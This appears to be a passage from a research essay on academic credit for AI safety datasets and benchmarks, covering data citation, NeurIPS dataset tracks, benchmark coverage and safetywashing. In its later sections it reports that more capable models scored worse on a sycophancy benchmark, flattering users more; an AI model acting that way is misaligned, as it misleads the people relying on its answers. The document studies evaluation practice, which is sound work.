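If a paper would earn 40 citations without public data, and sharing causes the whole citation advantage, then sharing would add about 1.7 citations at an advantage of 4.3%, 3.6 at 9% and 10 at 25%. Most papers get fewer than 40 citations. The median paper in Piwowar and Vision's sample had 16, so a 9% advantage would add about 1.4.

Whether the extra citations justify sharing data depends on how much work it takes. Piwowar and colleagues list several tasks, including deciding what to release, removing details that could identify patients, and formatting and documenting the data. They don't say how many hours this takes, but warn that it is often longer than people might guess.

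Suppose the researcher could otherwise write one 40-citation paper every six months, or about 1.5 citations per week of work. Preparing the data would then bring more citations than writing papers only if it took less than about one week at a 4.3% citation increase, just over two weeks at 9%, or six and a half weeks at 25%. Uploading a tidy spreadsheet takes only an afternoon, but three months of cleaning, relabelling and documentation would exceed all three limits. The prospect of citations may therefore persuade researchers to release data that are already in good order, but give them little reason to improve poor data.

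Piwowar and Vision suggest that even a citation advantage of 10% to 30% could motivate authors, since prestigious journals advertise their impact factors to three decimal places. That advertising shows that people in science care about small differences in citations, but not that they would spend months of work to gain them.

The citations may also arrive too late to help with a researcher's next job application. In the gene-expression data, the original teams published most of their own follow-up papers within two years, while other teams kept publishing theirs for at least six.

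### Reuse that citation counts miss

Some reuse brings the original authors no citation. Biologists often identify a dataset in the text by its accession number, the code a repository assigns to it, and may not cite the paper it came from. Piwowar and Vision searched for these codes and estimated that every 100 datasets deposited in a given year led to 40 papers by other teams within two years and more than 150 within five.

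In a sample of 138 citations to papers with public data, eight (6%) came from papers that had reused the data. Reuse therefore raised the count from 130 to 138, or about 6%, which would account for most of the 9% citation advantage of papers with public data. The sample is too small to be sure of this. Such papers may also gain citations because readers trust them more or find them through a link from the repository.

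Counting citations to the datasets themselves doesn't solve the problem. *Analyzing data citation practices using the Data Citation Index* (Robinson-García, Jiménez-Contreras and Torres-Salinas, 2015) examined a commercial index that links research data to the papers using them. In 2013, 88.1% of its 2.6 million records had no citations. The index relied on repositories to report which papers had used their data, so many of those datasets may have been used without a recorded citation.

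Citation conventions also differ by field. In the natural sciences, 92% of the citations went to individual datasets, while in the social sciences 96% went to "data studies", records that describe a piece of research together with its data. Counting only one kind would miss nearly all the citations in some fields. High counts can also mislead. In one branch of physics, the average dataset had 0.98 citations, with very little variation, which suggests that repositories had mostly linked each dataset to the one paper that produced it.

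The evidence closest to machine learning comes from medical imaging. In *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) read 500 machine-learning papers presented between 2014 and 2018 at MICCAI, a medical image computing conference. Of the 218 that used an existing public dataset, 47 (21.6%) referred to a dataset without formally citing it, for example by giving only its name or a web link in a footnote. In 11 instances, the dataset had no indexed publication or record to cite, which its creators could have fixed.

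Heller and colleagues also found that papers using public data had 60.8% more citations a year than papers using only private data. This mostly benefits the people who use public datasets, not those who built them. Of the 309 papers that used their own data, only 15 had released it by publication. The researchers could not control for author reputation.

Builders of safety datasets can also lose credit when their data is included in a newer dataset, because people who use the newer one may cite only that. A company that uses a dataset for internal testing may not cite it either, because it may publish nothing about the tests.

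### From shared data to safety benchmarks

The citation-advantage studies mostly compare papers whose main product is a finding, with and without public data. A safety benchmark is usually the main product of its paper. If its authors withheld all the items, nobody else could run the test without their help, so there would be few closed benchmarks to compare with open ones. Researchers' main choice is whether to build a benchmark or spend the time on something else, such as a new training method. The 9% estimate for sharing gene-expression data is no guide to that choice, which depends more on how many citations benchmark papers attract.

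The estimates apply more directly when a safety dataset is a by-product of other research. A team that develops a new jailbreak, for instance, can publish the method with or without the prompts it used. The 6.5% advantage for computer science in the French data may be the nearest available figure, although it covers a very broad field and doesn't adjust for the authors' reputation. The advantage could be larger in AI safety, because machine-learning researchers routinely test their systems on one another's data.

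A more serious limitation for the quality of safety datasets is that all these studies treat sharing as yes or no. A dataset that its authors corrected for five years counts the same as one they abandoned on the day they uploaded it. A few of the studies also compared shared datasets with one another and found little sign that extra effort brings more citations. Among the 41 cancer trials with public data, those that released raw measurements as well as processed results had no more citations than the others. In astrophysics, papers with ten times as much deposited data had only about 4% more citations, and the size of a code repository made no significant difference. Klebel and colleagues cite a study that found no link between how well datasets met common standards for reuse and how often people read or cited them.

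Size and format are crude signs of quality, and 41 trials is a small sample. A wrong answer in a safety benchmark can also do more harm than a badly formatted file, so users might pay more attention to a benchmark's quality. But none of these studies tracked citations after authors repaired a dataset, so they provide no evidence that maintaining a dataset earns academic credit.

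## Data journals and dataset tracks at conferences

Universities count papers when they hire and promote, so the simplest way to reward someone for building a dataset is to let them publish it as a paper. The number of journals that print mainly data papers multiplied after 2013, and some computing conferences opened separate tracks for datasets. A researcher who might once have left the data on a personal web page can now submit a paper describing it for peer review, list the published paper on a CV and collect citations.

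Data journals and dataset tracks widen what counts as a publication, but researchers still get the credit when their paper is accepted. These venues could therefore lead researchers to build more datasets and describe them better, while giving them little new reason to maintain those datasets.

### Contents, review and afterwards

Jiao, Li and Fang (2023), in *How are exclusively data journals indexed in major scholarly databases?*, describe the data paper as something researchers can cite in place of a dataset. A data paper explains how its authors collected the data, what the files contain and how to get them, and mostly leaves analysis to other papers. *Scientific Data*, a prominent data journal, recommends sections on background, methods, data records, technical validation and usage notes. For a set of test questions about household chemicals, the methods section would identify who wrote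 the questions, and the data records would list the files. The validation section would report how often two labellers agreed on the safe answer, and the usage notes might warn that every question is in English.

Authors tend to supply the information a journal's template calls for. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) examined 4,041 papers from *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, two data journals with different templates. In *Scientific Data*, 12.4% of papers stated limits on how far the data generalise or warned against particular uses, compared with 0.7% in *Data in Brief*. Of those *Scientific Data* papers, 61% had relevant text in the usage notes. The template may not explain the whole gap, because the journals may also differ in how strict their reviewers are.

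NeurIPS tells reviewers for its 2026 dataset track to scrutinise how the authors collected and curated the data, to confirm that they can open the dataset without contacting the authors, and to look for missing information about biases and limitations. For a benchmark, reviewers also consider whether another team could re-run it from the paper. Software checks the links and required fields before review. Reviewers had four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, which is too short to recheck thousands of labels.

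Some reviewers judge a dataset from its paper alone, without opening the data. When NeurIPS surveyed reviewers after the 2025 round, 11% of the 155 who replied had done this. If each of a paper's three reviewers independently had an 11% chance of skipping the data, all three would skip it for only about one paper in 750. But the track had 2,680 reviewers, and those who replied were probably more conscientious than the rest, so the true rate may be higher. If it were 50%, all three would skip the data for one paper in eight. A reviewer who reads only the description of a dataset will miss most wrong labels, which in Heesen's model gives authors more reason to submit early.

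A data paper stays fixed after acceptance, though its dataset may change. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues suspect that this is one reason data papers include so little information about future updates. They propose a format similar to an existing type of software publication, which lets authors publish updates as the program develops. Currently, someone who corrects 200 labels can upload a new version to the repository but can rarely publish the correction as a second paper.

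### Coverage in the citation databases

A data paper earns little formal credit if it is missing from the databases that universities and funders consult. Jiao and colleagues looked up 18 active English-language journals in which data papers make up more than half of the content. Web of Science covered eight of them and Scopus covered 11. Dimensions and OpenAlex, which are newer and less selective, covered all 18.

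Most of the data journals that the selective databases leave out are small. For data journal papers published up to the end of 2021, Scopus held about 90% as many as OpenAlex, and Web of Science about 75%. About half of the papers come from the *Journal of Chemical and Engineering Data*, which dates from 1959 and appears in all four databases. Without that journal, the figures fall to about 81% for Scopus and 60% for Web of Science. True coverage is slightly better than these percentages because OpenAlex lists some papers twice. Coverage can also start late, as with *Data in Brief*, which started in 2014 but is covered by Web of Science only from 2018.

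Both selective databases also label many data papers as ordinary articles. Of the 1,636 data papers in *Scientific Data*, Web of Science labelled 1,437 correctly and Scopus only 903. Mislabelling probably doesn't harm researchers, and might even help them with a committee that values data papers less than ordinary articles, but it makes it harder to study how much credit data papers bring.

These gaps hardly matter for safety datasets, since Röttger and colleagues found very few of them in journals. Conferences matter much more. NeurIPS publishes papers from its dataset track in the same proceedings as its other papers. NeurIPS (2026) put this first in the track's FAQ, which suggests that authors worry about it.

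### A trial in software research

The closest long-running trial in computing is the data paper track that Mining Software Repositories (MSR) opened in 2013. MSR is an annual conference for research on records of software development, such as code histories and bug reports. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues, 2021) identified 81 data papers presented at the conference between 2005 and 2018 and traced how other researchers had used them.

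Of the 81 data papers, six date from the eight years before the track opened and 75 from the six years after. This timing supports Kotti and colleagues' conclusion that the track spurred people to publish data papers, but it is weaker evidence that the track led researchers to produce more data. In a survey Kotti and colleagues ran in 2019 and 2020, data-paper authors said they had usually gathered the data for other research. Many of the datasets would presumably have existed without the track, though perhaps not in a form that anyone else could find or understand.

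The researchers measured use by reading the studies that cited each data paper. They called a citation strong if the citing study used the dataset and weak if it only mentioned the paper. Of 1,169 citations, 440 (38%) were strong, so a raw citation count would have overstated use by a factor of more than two and a half. Most weak citations gave the paper as an example of work on a topic.

Data from 53 of the 81 papers (65%) had been used in at least one study. The teams that built the datasets had used 37 of them, and 15 of those had no other users. Excluding these 15 leaves 38 datasets (47%) with at least one outside user. The case for rewarding data papers rests on their value to others, so 47% is the better figure for judging it. The researchers collected the citations in 2018, so the newest datasets had had little time to find users.

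Half of the strong citations went to two datasets, GHTorrent (165), a collection of data from the code-hosting site GitHub, and AndroZoo (57), a collection of Android apps. The other 79 papers averaged fewer than three each. GHTorrent's curators updated it regularly and handled bug reports, and Kotti and colleagues suggest that upkeep and citations reinforced each other. One case cannot show which came first, and data about GitHub would have attracted software researchers anyway.

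Data papers also earned fewer citations than other papers at the same conference, with a median of 5 and a mean of 9.8, compared with 10 and 16.9 for a random sample of other MSR papers from the same years. The comparison adjusts only for the year. Many of the data papers are four pages long, and short papers may attract fewer citations whatever their subject.

Whether five citations are a poor return depends on how much work the paper took. Of the 76 data-paper authors who answered the survey, 33 said a data paper takes them three months of work or less, and 43 said four months or more. Some respondents said they had counted data collection as part of a different paper, which may explain part of the spread. A team that already has the data can get an extra publication with little additional work. A team starting from nothing could spend half a year on a paper that earns about half as many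 citations as another kind of paper would. The track therefore probably encouraged the release of existing data more than the collection of new data.

Most surveyed authors said that publishing data was a worthwhile way to contribute to their field. Citations weren't the main motive they reported, and they did not agree that a data paper is an easy way to lengthen a CV. Kotti and colleagues acknowledge that people like to appear public-spirited in surveys, although the answers were anonymous. Authors and users also ranked publication as a data paper among the least important considerations in choosing a dataset, well below data quality and ease of use. A data paper gives a dataset's builder a publication to list, but these rankings suggest that it does little to attract users.

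Safety benchmarks could do better than the MSR datasets on some of these measures. MSR data papers mostly provide raw material for other people's studies, whereas developers can report a benchmark score for every new model and cite the benchmark each time. But use of the MSR datasets was uneven, much like developers' use of open safety datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review. A new venue can therefore give every accepted author a publication even if most of their datasets go unused.

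### Maintenance policies on paper

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared the journal papers they studied with 232 papers describing datasets in the NeurIPS track from 2021 to 2023. They used a language model to search each paper for particular kinds of information.

| Information in the paper | Two data journals | NeurIPS dataset papers |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance policy | 0.42% | 53.88% |
| Limits on how far the data generalise | 8.14% | 65.08% |
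| Social concerns, for data about people | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Who collected the data | 3.91% | 2.59% |
| Who labelled the data | 3.56% | 2.20% |

Only 17 of the 4,041 journal papers had a maintenance policy, meaning a statement about who looks after the data, how to report errors, or when the authors will update or withdraw it. In the NeurIPS sample, about 125 of 232 had one.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each venue requests. NeurIPS encouraged authors to attach structured documentation, and 91% of the papers did. Several of the recommended templates include questions about maintenance, while the journals did not ask for a maintenance policy in their instructions. The subject also matters, because measurements from a finished field trip may need no further work, while a machine-learning dataset that people keep downloading may need corrections for years.

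The researchers checked about 1% of the journal papers by hand and found that the language model's accuracy ranged from 72% to 97%, depending on the kind of information. Errors on that scale could distort the smallest figures in the table, but they could hardly produce a gap of 53 percentage points.

A stated maintenance policy does not prove that a dataset is maintained. The researchers counted any policy, however vague, and did not check whether anyone had carried it out. One journal paper they quote promises active maintenance, with updates every year and on request. Such a promise is quick to write before acceptance, when it might help the paper, but takes years to keep.

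The last two rows of the table show that encouragement has limits too. The documentation templates also include questions about who collected and labelled the data, but almost no NeurIPS authors described these people. This omission is serious for safety datasets because people from different backgrounds may disagree about which replies are harmful.

### Growth and rules at NeurIPS

NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that often did not fit the usual pattern of a paper about a new algorithm. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), submissions rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. Submissions to machine-learning conferences have risen sharply in general, so the track itself doesn't explain all of this growth. Still, nearly 2,000 submissions in a year show that many researchers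 consider a dataset or benchmark paper worth writing.

In 2024 the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 25.3% of submissions, or about 460 papers, and the main track accepted 25.8%. The organisers had deliberately brought the two tracks' standards closer together. Similar selectivity gives hiring committees less reason to discount a dataset paper. The other 1,360 or so dataset submissions earned no credit from NeurIPS, although their authors could submit them elsewhere.

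Dataset papers are hard to rank. The track's chairs noticed that these papers get higher and more closely bunched scores than others, partly because a dataset is seldom wrong in the way a proof or an algorithm can be. Reviewers also have to compare very different kinds of contributions. A set of scam messages in Hausa might get the same average score as yet another general test of chatbot safety, although only the first fills a gap. In 2025 the chairs therefore had senior reviewers rank the papers they oversaw and justify any that scored below the track's average.

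Documentation rules tightened over the same period. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) traces the changes at NeurIPS. At first the conference encouraged authors to use documentation templates, and required a public link and a licence. In 2022 it added structured metadata (machine-readable information about the dataset), and in 2023 it added disclosure of any use of language models. From 2025, authors had to provide the metadata in a standard format called Croissant and host the data on a public site intended to last.

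In 2025, most accepted papers included the required Croissant metadata file, though 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information. Few authors filled in an optional extension covering how they had collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) then announced, in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, that every dataset submission must include a minimal set of these fields and that reviewers would see a warning if they were missing.

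Authors mostly accepted the new requirements. Of the 851 who answered the 2025 survey, 63% thought the hosting and metadata rules were effective in raising quality standards, and 58% thought they made reviews fairer or more thorough. NeurIPS sent the survey after telling authors whether it had accepted their papers, so the answers may partly reflect those decisions. These figures also measure opinions about quality, not whether the datasets contain fewer wrong labels than before.

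Requirements to release data suit some safety tests badly. NeurIPS requires datasets from accepted papers to be public before the final version is published. This risks contamination, and releasing a test of dangerous knowledge could also help someone do harm. The reviewing guidelines allow restricted access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, if there is an established procedure for granting it. They give the example of a child-safety test that seems to lack proper restrictions, which reviewers may need to refer to ethics specialists. But a team that wants to keep its test items secret only so that scores remain meaningful has no obvious exemption, and may have to choose between publishing the paper and keeping the test useful.

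The NeurIPS rules also cover only part of the field. Winata and colleagues report that the main computational linguistics conferences, where many safety datasets appear, encourage but do not require authors to complete documentation forms, and that ICML and ICLR require no such documents for datasets.

### Accepted and rejected papers

If acceptance rewards careful work, accepted papers should show more of it than rejected ones. Winata and colleagues provide a small test of this. They developed DataRubrics, a scheme for rating datasets on 10 aspects of quality, including the source of the data, the labellers, originality and checks for errors. Experts used it to rate 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track between 2022 and 2024, some accepted and some rejected, and a second expert reviewed each set of ratings.

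The published comparison covers only whether papers described guidelines for collecting or labelling their data. Accepted and rejected papers did so at similar rates. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that NeurIPS's quality policy works even among the papers it rejects. On this reading, all submitters document their work because of the rules, and reviewers then choose among papers that already meet the standard. Rejected datasets would benefit too, and many of them presumably appear elsewhere later.

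A less favourable reading is that reviewers pay little attention to such practices and choose papers for other reasons, such as novelty or a popular topic. Some authors in NeurIPS's own survey complained that reviewers stressed new methods over practical value. The similarity would appear even if the rules had changed nobody's behaviour. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how common such guidelines were before NeurIPS promoted them, or at comparable conferences that did not promote them.

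The sample may also be too small to reveal a difference. If it contained 50 papers of each kind and about half of them described guidelines, chance could shift the gap by as much as 20 percentage points either way. Winata and colleagues re-examined 100 of the ratings and found that 26% were wrong, despite the second expert's review. If the ratings for guidelines had the same error rate and the errors were random, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 10 in the data. Many of the errors involved confusing human labelling with machine labelling, so the ratings for guidelines may be more accurate than the rest.

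Both explanations imply that an author gained little by exceeding the usual standard. Someone who spent an extra month writing better labelling instructions would have had about the same chance of acceptance as someone who wrote adequate ones. Rules can raise the minimum, as the metadata requirements did, but a venue that accepts a quarter of its submissions rewards extra care only if reviewers can see and value it.

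### Credit for examining old benchmarks

In 2025, 84% of the papers that the NeurIPS track accepted introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, so at most 16% could have been devoted purely to examining or improving existing ones. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and widened its scope. It argued that evaluation deserves study in its own right because studies often disagree as a result of how researchers designed and reported their evaluations (NeurIPS, 2026).

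The call for papers invites audits, reproductions and stress tests of earlier evaluations, negative results, and refinements of existing evaluation setups. It says that a submission need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the call also says the track already welcomed audits of existing datasets. But the reviewing guidelines now include a separate category for reproducing, auditing and stress-testing evaluations, and they tell reviewers that exposing a failure can count as original.

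Data journals and dataset tracks offer credit for finding errors in existing datasets, a task that the priority rule discourages. A doctoral student who finds that 60 of a safety benchmark's 500 reference answers are wrong, and that correcting them reverses the ranking of two chatbots, has a clear case for a paper. The student need not have built the benchmark, so the field no longer depends entirely on the goodwill of the benchmark's creators to find errors.

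Routine maintenance still doesn't qualify, because updating a scoring script after a software library changes, or answering 50 questions from users, produces no new insight about evaluation. Even for serious errors, the reward goes to the person who publishes the problem, who may not be the person who fixes it. The student could email the 60 corrections to the benchmark's maintainers that afternoon, but might prefer to hold them back for the next submission deadline. In 2026, NeurIPS announced its decisions more than four months after that deadline. Once somebody has published an audit, the next person to check the corrected version has much less to report.

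New datasets face stricter requirements under the wider scope. Authors must state which claims about AI systems their dataset can support, on what assumptions and with what limitations, and the reviewing guidelines say that a dataset released without this statement does not meet the bar. For a safety benchmark, they would have to say, for instance, whether a high score shows that a model refuses dangerous requests in general or only those phrased like the test items. If reviewers enforce the rule, it could improve construct validity more than another metadata field would, because authors would have to defend what they claim to measure.

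The early results from 2026 give little evidence of whether this is happening. NeurIPS (2026) gave the track one best-paper award and two runner-up places, chosen from 15 candidates, and gave the main track four awards and two runner-up places. Such prizes raise the standing of evaluation work, but very few people receive them. Reproductions also gained a separate outlet when the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event for checking published results, became an official NeurIPS track. The challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers, which can be about any area of machine learning.

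A better measure should be possible, because authors had to declare the main type of contribution in each 2026 submission. If the wider scope has changed what researchers do, audits and reproductions should make up a growing share of accepted papers over the next few years. If the share stays small, few submissions of such papers would suggest that the credit is still too small, while frequent rejections would suggest that reviewers have not adopted the new criteria.

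## Why some risks are measured more than others

Some risks are much easier to build a benchmark for than others. If academic credit pushes researchers towards the easier ones, safety testing could stay narrow no matter how many datasets they publish.

### Convenient subjects

Suppose a research group is choosing between two projects. One tests whether chatbots refuse to write insults about ethnic groups. The group can generate 2,000 prompts from templates in an afternoon, have a language model mark the replies, and report a single refusal rate. Models will probably differ enough to rank clearly, and the group can borrow methods from dozens of earlier papers on toxic language and compare results with them. The other project tests whether a chatbot gradually encourages a lonely user to cut off their friends. Each item is a long conversation that trained people have to judge, and they may disagree.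 Either project would produce one paper, but the second might take ten times as long.

Inconvenient benchmarks may also be used less once they exist. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. To keep the work manageable, they left out benchmarks that required human scoring, involved multi-turn conversations, lacked public data or used languages that would have limited their choice of models. They later dropped four more on which the best model barely outscored the median one. This was sensible, since the study still took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips. But if other researchers choose the same way, a benchmark on an awkward subject costs more to build and is cited less.

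### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues found that convenient designs dominate. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints and papers from major AI conferences for the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". After discarding irrelevant papers, they coded the benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new practices, at about 160 benchmarks, then continued to 210 to make sure. A second researcher checked each entry.

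This procedure is better at finding out which practices exist than how common they are, because the 210 benchmarks are not a random sample. Yu and colleagues advise treating the exact counts as indicative. Even so, some of the majorities are large:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Relies mainly or only on the share of pass-or-fail outcomes | 166 | 79% |
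| Tests single, isolated exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

The review also reports that 66% of the benchmarks do not specify the risks they uncover. This figure probably refers to benchmarks that don't state their full scope, rather than ones that don't name a topic, because Yu and colleagues give it while arguing that authors should state which risks a benchmark covers and which it leaves out.

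Besides the 170 benchmarks of risks known in advance, 33 tested for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipated. Five covered problems that are well understood in other fields but neglected in safety testing, such as models failing on unfamiliar kinds of data. Only two explored risks that nobody had foreseen, but this is weak evidence of bad incentives because nobody can write test questions for a danger they haven't thought of. The small number of severity scales is stronger evidence, since builders could add one to most existing tests.

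### Equal scores, unequal harm

Suppose two chatbots each receive one million risky requests and fail on 1% of them, so each fails 10,000 times. All of the first chatbot's failures are crude insults. The second produces 9,900 insults and 100 workable sets of instructions for making a nerve agent. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, both score 99%. If each insult counted as 1 and each set of instructions as 1,000, the first chatbot's failures would total 10,000 and the second's 109,900, about 11 times as much.

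The weight of 1,000 is arbitrary, which helps explain why builders avoid severity scales. They would have to defend the scale to reviewers, whereas they can report a pass rate with little defence.

Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

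Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 80.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. These rates are similar, but sexual content made up 5.93% of conversations in WildChat and violence or extremism only 0.79%. Multiplying each share by the rate at which the model failed to refuse gives an estimated exposure of about 1.15% of conversations for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism. This nearly tenfold difference does not account for how much harm each kind of failure does.

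Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers to show that a benchmark can include both frequency and severity. They took the frequency of each problem from a national survey and the severity levels from a clinical assessment tool, then asked experts to set the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT.

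These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of people harmed, and the language model's grades for the replies exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of 30 sampled items. The exercise shows that academics can build and write up a severity-weighted test under the existing rewards, but that they need a lot of outside evidence to cover even one topic in one country.

### Tests that track general ability

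Safety tests cover fewer risks than they appear to if tests with different names measure the same thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect how capable a model is. If they do, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, a practice called safetywashing.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is

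capability score(i) = w₁·B(i,1) + w₂·B(i,2) + … + w₁₂·B(i,12)

where B(i,j) is the model's rescaled score on test j and w is the weight the analysis gives that test. This one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.

Finally, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability score. The correlation is 100% if the two orders match, −100% if one reverses the other and around zero if they are unrelated. With five models, for example, swapping first place with second and fourth with fifth gives 80%. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

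| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common human falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Reads the answer correctly | 76.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
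| BBQ, answer missing from the text | Doesn't fill the gap with a stereotype | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative correlation between sycophancy scores and general ability means that more capable models flattered users more. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general ability. They advise builders to report the correlation with general ability for every new safety benchmark and to look for safety properties that don't improve automatically with ability. They also ask developers not to claim progress in safety unless safety has improved by more than general ability would explain.

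The study suggests that companies safetywash for publicity and researchers do it to win grants, but it measured scores rather than motives. Dataset builders may also have an incentive to make tests on which each new model does better. Developers can advertise those results, so such tests may get more use than ones on which new models do worse. TruthfulQA, the safety dataset that appeared in the most releases in Röttger and colleagues' sample, fits this explanation, but it is also older than most of its rivals, which could explain its popularity just as well.

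### Does a correlation make a test useless?

A property can matter for safety even if it improves as models become more capable. A chatbot has to know that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas before it can warn anyone, and a hospital choosing a chatbot has no reason to value safe advice less because it came from general knowledge.

Ren and colleagues argue that if scores on a valid safety test closely track capability, the property it measures will probably improve as models do, so researchers should work on problems that will persist. The correlation is relevant to how researchers should spend their time, but it doesn't show that the property is unimportant. The argument also assumes that the trend will continue in rare, high-stakes situations. Ren and colleagues reply that if models still fail in such situations, the existing benchmarks don't capture those failures. That is a stronger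 reason to build better tests of the property than to abandon it.

The correlation could also arise because the companies that train the most capable models spend the most on safety training, so their models score higher on both capability and safety. This explanation is weaker for TruthfulQA, because Ren and colleagues found that its scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants.

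A low correlation doesn't make a test good, either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Later tests

Desai and colleagues partly confirm these results with newer models. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on tests of ability than with rankings on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability was strongly negative, so more able models tended to rank lower. Correlations among refusal benchmarks and among bias benchmarks were often near zero or negative. Some of the tests may be poor, but Desai and colleagues warn that the concept may also have several parts. For example, a model that refuses to help with bomb-making may still reveal somebody's home address.

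Sharing a format predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models better than sharing a concept did. When the researchers used both as predictors, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. Rankings were especially similar among benchmarks scored by a language model. If builders all choose the same cheap scoring method, tests of ten different risks may therefore provide less varied evidence than their labels suggest.

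BBQ is an example of how this can leave bias poorly measured. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests (a difference of 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

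For agents, how closely safety scores track general ability can depend on the scoring formula. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether recorded agent behaviour was unsafe. When accuracy on safe and unsafe records counted equally, model rankings had a 71% correlation with those on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 16% when only accuracy on safe records counted. R-Judge's official metric, which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of alarms that were right, has a worse problem, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 and beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

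Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable small samples are. The correlation was 85% among their first nine models but 16% among all 20. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is larger, but still too small to put much weight on any single percentage in their table.

Tests of what models tend to do may depend less on ability than tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and users' ratings of the models. But tests that don't track ability don't necessarily all measure the same aspect of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to select such tests and found that many correlated very weakly with each other, except for three jailbreak tests.

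### What companies choose to announce

A benchmark becomes much better known when a major company features it in a model launch. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, highlighted in press releases and blog posts for 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks and classified each by what its creators said it measured.

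The most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. Mathematics, reasoning and coding dominated the top 15, and tests of agents became more common during the year. Baack and colleagues classify two of the 231 benchmarks, both of health advice, as covering accuracy and safety, so their statement that none addressed bias, potential harms or safety is a slight exaggeration. None of the 231 tested resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) or how models portray race and gender.

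The study covers only what companies advertise and leaves out model cards, where developers usually report safety results. A safety benchmark can therefore influence a company's decisions without appearing in an announcement, but its builders miss the publicity that a mathematics benchmark might get.

Publicity can change a dataset's role, as it did with GPQA. Its creators wrote its difficult science questions partly for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. GPQA Diamond, a subset of those questions, was the second most popular benchmark in the announcements, where companies used it to advertise their models' ability. A builder could reasonably conclude that a safety dataset is more likely to become well known if it doubles as a hard exam.

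Companies can also ignore a builder's advice about how to use a test. BBQ includes questions whose answers are in the text, meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nonetheless presented results on these easier questions as a measure of safety. Builders gain little from carefully limiting what a score means if the best-known users disregard those limits.

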